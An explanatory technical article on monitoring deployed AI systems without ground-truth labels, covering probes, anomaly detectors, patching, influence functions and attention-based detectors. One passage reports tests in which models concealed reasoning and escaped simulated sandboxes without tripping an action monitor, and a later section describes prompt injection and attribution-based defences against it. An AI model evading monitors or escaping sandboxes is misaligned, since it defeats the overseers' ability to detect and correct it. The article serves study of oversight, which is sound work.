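# Monitoring deployed AI systems without ground truth: which interpretability tools still work

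## Where a monitoring method needs the correct answer

Monitoring a deployed AI system means examining what it does while people are using it, to catch mistakes and misbehaviour in time to act on them. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the degree that observers can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Telling whether it is functioning as intended is the hard part, because users' questions, unlike the ones developers test a model on before release, don't come with known answers.

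The *ground truth* for a given case is the correct answer, or whether the system behaved as intended. A *label* is a recorded judgement of the ground truth for one case. That judgement can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, and any of them can be wrong.

Researchers developed many interpretability techniques on tasks with known answers. A tool cannot monitor a deployed system without ground truth if it needs the correct answer to score each new case. Tools that need labels only at some other stage, as most probes and anomaly detectors do, may still work.

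### What a monitor has to go on

Language models are now commonly used to review the work of other language models. The reviewing model reads the other model's actions (the commands it issues and the text it returns), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this kind of review depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Their evidence comes from AISI's testing of frontier models before release.

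*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better than older ones at keeping a particular item out of their written reasoning when asked, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI then had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release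 version with the safeguards off, so the figure measures what the model can do when it tries and is weak evidence of how often it would try. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

As visible reasoning becomes a weaker basis for oversight, the network's internal activations become a more important one. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists internal activations and circuits among five sources of oversight signal. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent, and name actions and activations as the other things to monitor.

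### Activations, and the tools that read them

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs an altered list. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 entries. The model already computes activations to produce its answer, so reading them takes little extra computation.

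A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and scores whether some property is present, such as whether a conversation is about something dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used it for diagnosis, testing what information a linear classifier could recover from each layer of a frozen network. Later researchers used probes as live safety monitors to detect high-stakes conversations, deceptive intent and other things. Probes often detect these earlier and with less compute than a classifier that reads the text.

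An *attribution method* divides credit for a model's output among parts of the input (such as the words that pushed the model towards its verdict), training examples, or components inside the network. *Activation patching* finds the responsible components by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking which copies change the output.

An *anomaly detector* estimates what is usual from a set of normal cases and scores a new case by its distance from that estimate, so it needs no description or examples of misbehaviour.

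### Why the labels are missing

Some systems get labels automatically, such as an advertising model that predicts whether a user will click, where the answer is known within moments. For many other applications, according to Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, labels are expensive, late and unreliable. Their example is a medical system that makes diagnoses from images. Labelling even a small sample of its images takes time and specialist knowledge, and the annotators may disagree.

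A label may also never arrive, or responding to an alarm may make it impossible to obtain. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists both problems. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because a model predicted default will never learn whether the borrower would have paid. Fifteen of the sources report missing ground truth as a difficulty. Eight offer ways to address it, mainly substitute measures, but how closely these track what they replace is still an open problem.

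Language models and agents present a further difficulty that more money can't solve. To label conversations for a monitor that detects whether an agent is concealing its purpose, someone would first have to find out whether the agent was doing so. Anyone who could do that reliably would need the monitor only to save time.

### Fitting, scoring, setting a threshold, checking

A method can need labels at four points:

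- when someone fits it, that is, sets its internal parameters from examples;
- when it computes a score for a new case;
- when someone chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm;
- when someone checks whether the alarms, and the silences, were right.

A monitoring method cannot run on live traffic if it needs the correct answer to score each case. A method that needs correct answers only for fitting, setting thresholds or checking can still run, because people can select and label cases for those steps at their own pace.

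Activation patching, in its usual form, needs the correct answer for scoring. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component deals with the landmark. The measure Heimersheim and Nanda trust most is the logit of the correct answer (the model's raw score for that next word) minus the logit of an incorrect one. A researcher who didn't know that the Colosseum is in Rome could not calculate this difference. A user's request for help with a contract comes with neither a known correct answer nor a matching prompt that differs in one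 fact. The most ordinary kind of performance tracking also needs correct answers, because an error rate compares predictions with true labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review of the field, therefore turns to other techniques for settings without labels, such as measures of the model's uncertainty.

A probe needs its labels earlier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), researchers fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, to pick out conversations in which a lot is at stake. Each probe computes

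p = sigmoid( f(A; θ) )

where A stands for the activations and θ for the parameters that training has settled. The function f combines them into a single number, for example by averaging over the tokens or by taking the highest-scoring stretch of text, and the sigmoid squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing on the right-hand side is a label. Labels came in while the researchers were choosing θ; from then on the probe can score every conversation that passes, and could go on doing so if no label ever arrived again. Nothing in the formula registers, though, that θ has gone out of date.

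An anomaly detector can do without examples of misbehaviour even in fitting. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that works on the change each layer makes to the activations. From a *calibration set*, examples put aside to fix what counts as normal, the method takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every entry in that change. A new input that produces the change δ then gets, for that layer, the score

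s = ‖ (δ − μ) / σ ‖

which is its distance from the mean with each entry measured in its own standard deviations. Say an entry averages 2.0 on the calibration set with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new input brings it to 4.0. That is four standard deviations, and it weighs more than a larger jump in an entry that always varies a lot.

Defining "normal" still requires a judgement, because someone has to vouch for the calibration examples. One of the comparison methods in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) measures distance from the average of safe examples only, so someone had to separate safe examples from unsafe ones before the method could be applied. Making one judgement about a whole batch takes far less work than judging each live case, but this approach can still fail if the batch contains examples of what the detector is meant to catch.

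The threshold can come from the same clean batch. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The detector learns from benign data alone, and its threshold is the score that only a chosen share β of the benign examples exceed. With β at 1%, it flags about one harmless prompt in a hundred, as long as live traffic resembles the benign set. This procedure doesn't measure how many jailbreaks score above the threshold.

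To find that out, someone has to know which prompts were jailbreaks, and no design can avoid the need for ground truth here. Klaise and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector's training objective is only a proxy for how well it detects. Some methods rely on assumptions instead of labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that looks for a decline in a model's performance without using labels from live data. It has statistical guarantees of few false alarms when the data change harmlessly and reliable detection when the change does damage. The guarantees hold under certain assumptions, and unlabelled traffic may not be enough to show whether a given deployment meets them. Most published monitors have had much less scrutiny. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer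 no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

The term "ground truth" is confusing partly because people use it both for the correct verdict and for the correct explanation of how a model reached its verdict. Suppose a model looks for fractures in X-rays, and the hospital prints a mark on the films of urgent cases. The correct verdict depends on whether the patient's bone is broken, while the correct explanation depends on whether the model based its verdict on the bone or on the mark. An explanation that points to the mark can therefore be entirely correct even if the diagnosis is wrong.

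According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and researchers can at best simulate something like it. The chapter distinguishes an explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it approximates the model's predictions, from its accuracy, which is how well it predicts unseen data. If the model is often wrong, an explanation with high fidelity will often be wrong about the world too.

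A probe that flags dangerous conversations makes a prediction about the conversation, so anyone with labelled conversations can test it, even if nobody knows whether the model itself uses the pattern the probe detects. In patching, the experimenter already knows the correct answer, for example "Rome", and uses it in the score to investigate how the model reaches that answer, which is not yet known. The objection that interpretability lacks ground truth therefore applies to explanations, and to an alarm only where the alarm depends on an explanation.

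### Counting hits and false alarms

Once some cases have labels, a few metrics can measure how good a monitor is. In an invented example, a monitor has scored 10,000 conversations, 100 of them bad.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm (198 of 9,900, or 2%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are bad cases (80 of 278, or about 29%). Precision is low here because harmless conversations outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

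All three figures depend on the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table only narrows the AUROC to between 0.784 and 0.996. Across all pairs of one bad and one harmless conversation, only the bad one set off the alarm in 78.4%, so it must have scored higher, and only the harmless one did in 0.4%. In the remaining pairs, both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order is unknown. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator uses.

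The figures also require different labels. The false positive rate can be measured from harmless cases alone, which are plentiful. Precision requires reviewers to judge each alarm, which they may already be doing. Recall depends on the 20 bad conversations that set off no alarm, and routine monitoring doesn't reveal those.

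## Attribution and patching methods

Activation patching and influence functions, in their usual form, need the correct answer to score a case. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients, which attribute an output to parts of the input, need only a choice of which output to explain. Researchers can run all four on unlabelled traffic by using the model's own output in place of the correct answer. The results then describe what the model did but don't show whether it was right. Several groups have still built monitors from attributions, most by using labels when fitting the monitor.

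### Patching one sentence, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to work out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They focused on the model's *attention heads*, units that give each earlier token a weight and copy information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

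Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the original sentence and saves the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in a near-copy with a different right answer. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes "John" the right next word.
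3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites one head's output with the one saved from the clean run.

The score starts from the logit difference, LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John"), and places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | LD |
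|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 14.5 | −2.5 |
| Patched | 13.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |

The effect is (0.5 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 0.5, so this head's clean output restores half of the lost preference for "Mary". An effect of 0 means the head made no difference, and a negative effect means its clean output pushed the model further from "Mary". The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next head.

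Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, so they had no right answer. They also used a finer version of patching that changes a head's effect on one later component at a time. With it they found three late heads that copy the right name to the output, two that lower its logit, and eventually a circuit of 26 heads.

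Patching results depend heavily on the corrupted sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda list several variants for this task. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" changes both the answer and its position in the sentence. Swapping the two names throughout changes the answer but keeps its position, so patching doesn't detect heads that track only position. Writing "Alice gave" removes the repeated name and reveals the heads that respond to repetition. Patching can't detect a component that handles something the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a name.

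### What live traffic lacks

Live traffic comes with neither the right answer nor a matched corrupted sentence. The indirect-object task is popular partly because its answer is easy to supply. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on this task, gives the single-token answer as one reason for choosing the task.

The right answer is the easier of the two to replace. If someone swaps "Mary" and "John" in the formula for the effect, the numerator and denominator both change sign and the result stays the same. The label is therefore needed only to choose which two words to compare and to judge whether a return to the clean behaviour is an improvement. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) addresses the second use. On sentences the model gets wrong, a higher normalised score means the model is more wrong. The paper takes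 the absolute value of the denominator so that a rising score always means movement towards the right name, but this only works if the right name is known.

Zhang and Nanda also test a metric that needs no labels, the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The patching effect is then the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" 80%, "John" 10% and all other words together 10%. The corrupted run gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and the patched run gives 45%, 45% and 10%. Patching reduces the divergence from 1.46 to 0.31, so the head restores most of the clean behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so these figures would be the same if "John" were correct.

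On the indirect-object task, the two measures identified mostly the same parts of the model. When the repeated name was swapped, both measures flagged three of the four heads that suppress the wrong name, the two heads that make the right name less likely, and one of two *induction heads*, which in this task help signal that a name has occurred before. Zhang and Nanda still recommend the logit difference because it gives finer control over what the experiment measures. For monitoring, the more important result is that patching remains informative about the mechanism without the label.

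Methods that replace the matched sentence have greater drawbacks. One method adds random noise to the internal representation of the important words. It needs no second sentence, but someone still has to say which words are important. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can push the model into states it never normally enters. Under noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it. In a test of factual recall, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word-swapping did. Another method overwrites a component with zeros or with its average over a reference dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this disturbs everything the component contributes, including the text's language and grammar, so the result no longer isolates one fact.

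Exhaustive patching also takes one run per component, which *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) says requires too much computation for the largest models. Even in GPT-2 small, patching every head would take 144 extra runs for one sentence, or more than 2,000 if each head were patched separately at each token. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once. For each activation, it subtracts the corrupted value from the clean value and multiplies the result by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes (*Conversations*, 2025). One backward pass through the network yields every gradient. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this method misses important components, and they offer a corrected version and a way to bound the probability of remaining misses. Attribution patching still requires a pair of prompts and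 a score to differentiate.

### Influence functions

Patching assigns credit to parts of the network. An influence function assigns it to training examples, by estimating how the model's error on a new case would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. In its standard form the influence of a training example z on a test case is

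influence = − ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. It is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts extra weight on z into a shift in the fitted parameters. ∇L(test) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test case, and computing that loss requires the test case's label.

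A two-class classifier shows how influence scores depend on the label. If the model gives class 1 the probability p = sigmoid(θ·x), the gradient of its loss is (p − y)x, where y is the true class, 0 or 1. When p = 0.9, the gradient is −0.1x if the true class is 1 and 0.9x if it is 0. Changing the label from 1 to 0 therefore reverses the sign of every influence score and makes it nine times as large. Someone who doesn't know y can substitute the model's prediction, class 1, and still find the training examples that mattered most, because the ranking by score will be either correct or exactly reversed. They won't know whether those examples helped or did harm. With more than two possible answers, as in a language model, different labels can also produce different orderings.

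*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's prediction in place of the true label when computing influence scores. A positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) took responses from an AI assistant and looked for the training sequences that had made them more likely. Analysing the assistant's own model would have taken too much computation, so they used four smaller models that had not been further trained to act as assistants. Because influence patterns varied a good deal with model size, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model.

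Most of the computation in influence functions goes into searching the training data. In the implementation that *Usable XAI* (2024) describes, the part of the formula involving the new case and the Hessian is computed once per case, but each candidate training example needs its own gradient. The paper's test used 100 candidates per case, a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. The output is a ranked list of documents, with no score for how suspicious the case is. Influence functions are therefore better suited to investigating an incident that another monitor has found.

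### Gradients with respect to the input

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive a chosen output is to small changes in each part of the input. For a language model, that output can be the logit of the word it has just generated. The method requires no labels and only one backward pass.

Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Suppose a toxicity score rises with the strength x of an insult until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and saliency gives the insult no credit for a score it entirely caused. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input:

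IG = (x − x′) × average of ∂f/∂x along the path

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full difference between f(2) and f(0). In practice, the average is approximated over a number of steps, each of which requires computing a gradient. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are needed to come within 5%. The baseline plays a similar role to the corrupted sentence in patching, but a generic baseline, such as an all-black image, can be used for every case. Different baselines give different attributions, and how best to choose one is an open question.

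Integrated gradients can show which words in a patient's notes led a model to recommend a certain dose of a drug, but the attributions don't show whether the dose is wrong. An alarm also needs a way to recognize bad attributions, which can be built from normal cases. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses ThirdEye, a failure predictor for self-driving systems, as a comparison. ThirdEye computes a map of which pixels the driving model relied on and turns it into a suspiciousness score. One version averages the map, and another measures how badly a network fitted to such maps reconstructs it. Neither version needs examples of crashes. According to the same paper, computing the maps may be too slow for monitoring a car as it drives.

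### GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, a gradient-based method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to an image classifier without using the correct or predicted label. GradNorm computes the KL divergence between the classifier's prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes, then measures the size of that divergence's gradient. Huang and colleagues expected the gradient to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

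They obtained the best results from the weights of the last layer alone, adding up the absolute values of the gradient. The score then reduces to a product:

S = (sum of |h|) × (sum over classes of |p − 1/C|)

where h stands for the activations entering the last layer and p for the probability of each class. Say there are three classes and the activations sum to 10. A confident prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% scores about 11.3, and an uncertain one of 40%, 30% and 30% scores about 1.3. It makes no difference to the score which class receives the 90%, so a confident mistake looks exactly like a confident correct answer.

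On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.863 over four sets of images from other categories, compared with 0.827 for the best earlier method tested. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, GradNorm missed 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while the earlier method missed 71.0%. The calculation involves only the last layer, so it takes almost no compute. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the missing label with the class the model had predicted, a more obvious choice than the uniform target. This did far worse, with a miss rate 48 percentage points higher on one of the four image sets.

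GradNorm performed less well in later tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, tested it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. GradNorm's AUROC was 0.549 for inputs close to the training data and 0.576 for distant ones, compared with 0.880 and 0.907 for a simpler method that uses the model's highest class probability. On ImageNet, GradNorm did better than the simpler method on distant inputs (0.903 against 0.852) and slightly worse on close ones. GradNorm needs no labels, but an operator would need some to find out whether it does better or worse than the simpler method on their own system. *GAIA* (2023) instead measures abnormalities in the attribution gradients for all the output classes, also without labels. The average AUROC of its better variant ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 across four test settings.

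### Tracing an agent's action to its source

In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them. Whether the agent has been hijacked depends largely on which text caused its action, so an attribution is nearly enough to detect this kind of misbehaviour.

*AttriGuard* (2026) builds on this. It classifies each of an agent's tool calls (requests to another program, such as one that sends an email) as either supported by the user's request or driven by text the agent has read along the way. In normal work, the request is the main cause of the action, and the other text supplies details such as a date or an address. *CausalArmor* (2026) does a similar check by leaving out one piece of the context at a time and having a separate model score the action again. That model scores all the shortened versions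 in a single batch, once per sensitive decision. If a piece looks suspicious, another model rewrites the context to remove malicious instructions, which accounts for most of the overhead. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses attribution to find the short stretch of context behind an action, then passes only that stretch to a language model, which checks it against a list of rules.

None of these attributions requires a correct answer. Defining an attack still requires a judgement about intended behaviour, because a user may legitimately ask an agent to carry out the instructions in an email. *AttriGuard* therefore counts only influence beyond what the user's task warrants, so someone or something has to decide what the task warrants. The approach also does not help against an agent that misbehaves without outside prompting.

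### Lookback Lens

Most errors can't be recognised by their source alone, so other monitors learn from labelled examples which patterns of attribution accompany errors. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor for *contextual hallucinations*, which are statements that a supplied document doesn't support. It is based on the idea that a model may be hallucinating when it attends more to its own recent words than to the document.

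For each attention head, the method computes

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) is the average attention weight per token of the document and A(new) is the average per token the model has already generated. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a 400-token article and 20% to the 20 tokens written so far. The averages are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is about 0.17. The head is giving each of its own words five times the weight of a word in the article, although the article gets most of the total.

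Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in the main experiments, has 1,024 heads, each of which gives one ratio at each step. Computing these ratios requires no labels. Chuang and colleagues average the ratios over a stretch of text and feed them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier fitted to labelled text. The labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which marked the unsupported passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. On 70 summaries that people also checked, its judgements agreed with theirs 97% of the time.

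| AUROC | Same task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, passages marked in advance | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Probe on layer 28, passages marked in advance | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Probe on layer 28, eight-token windows | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |

The rows for eight-token windows are closest to live use, where nobody has marked the suspect passages beforehand. In those rows, a probe on the model's activations did much better on the task it was fitted to than on a new one. Lookback Lens's performance dropped less on a new task, but an AUROC of 0.66 is still a weak basis for an alarm. It was more useful for choosing between drafts. When the model wrote eight versions of each short chunk of a summary and kept the one that Lookback Lens scored highest, the number of summaries with unsupported content fell from 510 to 414 in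 1,000, on a dataset the classifier was not trained on.

For models that describe images, *PAS* (2025) detects hallucinations without a classifier. Its hallucination score is the share of attention going to previously generated words, which requires no training or additional runs of the model. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) compares whole fragments of text instead of tokens. It also finds that unsupported fragments draw more on the earlier part of the model's own answer, but it uses a trained classifier to make the decision.

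### Carrying an attention monitor to another model

A new model ordinarily requires new labelled answers. Chuang and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting a linear map from the heads of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to those of the 7-billion-parameter version, to let the larger model use the smaller one's classifier. When the passages were marked in advance, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on a new task, compared with 0.84 for a classifier fitted to the larger model.

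*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared two unrelated models with the same number of layers and heads, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found almost no correlation (0.04) between their lookback ratios at the same positions. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what a network computes if the following weights are adjusted to match, so a head's number has no fixed meaning. The LEMON monitor's output doesn't change under such reorderings. It builds on *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), which treats tokens as points in a graph and attention as the links between them.

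Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted LEMON to labelled answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for the model's own word probabilities and 0.515, close to chance, for Lookback Lens transferred in the same way. On ten other models with new datasets, LEMON averaged 0.677. It therefore needs labels from other models but not from the one it monitors. A language model produced some of these labels. On Llama-2-13B, LEMON added 6 to 8% to generation time, mostly for extracting the attention weights and updating the graph.

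Attention weights are hard to obtain because fast implementations of attention never store them. For a layer with 32 heads, the full table takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compute the statistics that five published detectors use, including Lookback Lens, without building the table. On the open model Qwen3-8B, this makes one pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. Their program processes finished answers, so it can't yet stop a model mid-sentence.

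Volodichev and colleagues also show that monitoring can work without access to the monitored model's internals. A small open model can process the document and the monitored model's answer, and a classifier can then use the small model's attention and activations. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the reader, this method beat the best of nine language-model judges on two of three benchmarks. The classifier still required labelled examples, which can be misleading. On one of the benchmarks, before filtering, a classifier using only word counts from the answers reached an AUROC of 0.84. Detectors can score well on such data by picking up quirks of wording unrelated to whether the document supports the answer.

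### Attribution graphs

Attention weights cover only one kind of component. An *attribution graph* maps how the input words, the network's internal features and its possible outputs influenced one another on a single input. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages.

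1. They replace part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a substitute network that they train to give nearly the same output using only a few active features at a time, many of which people can interpret.
2. For each step of reasoning, they trace influence backwards from the model's likely next words to the features and input tokens behind them.
3. They summarise the graph in a fixed list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely the links connect them.
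4. A classifier uses this list to predict whether the step is correct.

The method needs labels only to train and test the classifier. For synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a larger language model and a program that evaluated the expressions agreed on its label. For GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. In a check on the synthetic problems, that model agreed with people on 84.1% of steps, but agreement beyond chance was only fair.

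| | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect steps in the data | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| AUROC, best comparison method | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |
| False positive rate at 95% recall, CRV | 37% | 79% | 80% |

CRV had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, but an operator who set it to catch 95% of the errors would get mostly false alarms. Errors are so rare in the arithmetic data that only about 3% of the alarms would be real errors. On GSM8K about 8% would be real, hardly better than picking steps at random. The patterns also varied between tasks. A classifier fitted to arithmetic scored only 0.570 on GSM8K, less than a simple measure based on the model's output logits (0.626). Fitting one classifier to all three tasks restored most of the performance, so anyone using CRV would need labels for each kind of reasoning they expected to monitor.

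CRV also requires too much computation for live traffic. Training its transcoders took 32 Nvidia H200 processors and 10 billion tokens, and each reasoning step then needs its own graph, with up to 4,096 feature nodes. These graphs are slow to build because the program needs a separate backward pass to find the links into each node, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same software. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read outputs or activations, and they present it as a research tool.

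CRV's advantage is that a flagged step comes with a clue about what may have gone wrong. In one example, the model was computing 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies attribution graphs to failures already identified using benchmark answers. In one mathematics problem, the graph traced the model's wrong choice mainly to the marker at the start of every text, with very little contribution from the reasoning in the prompt.

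## Probes trained on labelled examples

A probe works directly from the model's activations, without attribution. Once fitted on labelled examples, it can score new inputs without labels, but any mistake in the original labels stays in the probe until someone refits it.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a company wants to flag conversations about dangerous topics. It collects texts, labels each one 1 (dangerous) or 0 (harmless), runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each text is now represented by a list of numbers, a, with a label, y.

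One way to turn these into a probe is *logistic regression*, which gives a text the score

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where w contains a weight for each activation, w·a is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The fitting program adjusts w and b to minimise the average over all the texts of

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

which is small when p is close to the label.

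A simpler way is *difference in means*. The builder averages the activations of the dangerous texts (μ₁) and of the harmless ones (μ₀), and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this method to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It fits each probe to 1,600 sentences and counts a new sentence as grammatical if sigmoid(w·a) is above 0.5, or equivalently if w·a is above 0.

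Here is an invented example with four texts and only two activations:

| Text | Label | Activations | Difference in means, w = (4, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, English | 1 | (3, 2) | 12 | 4 |
| Dangerous, French | 1 | (1, −2) | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, English | 0 | (−1, 2) | −4 | −4 |
| Harmless, French | 0 | (−3, −2) | −12 | −4 |

The dangerous texts average (2, 0) and the harmless ones (−2, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0). Logistic regression with no limit on the size of its weights approaches the direction (2, −1), which cancels out the effect of language. With a threshold of 0, both probes classify all four texts correctly.

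Suppose a new conversation has activations (2, 1). The first probe scores it 8 and the second scores it 3, so both raise an alarm without anyone having to know whether the conversation is dangerous.

The threshold of 0 works for difference in means because the two averages lie at equal distances on either side of zero. If the first activation were 5 higher in every text, the harmless texts would score 16 and 8 and set off the alarm too. The builder would have to subtract the overall average first or move the threshold.

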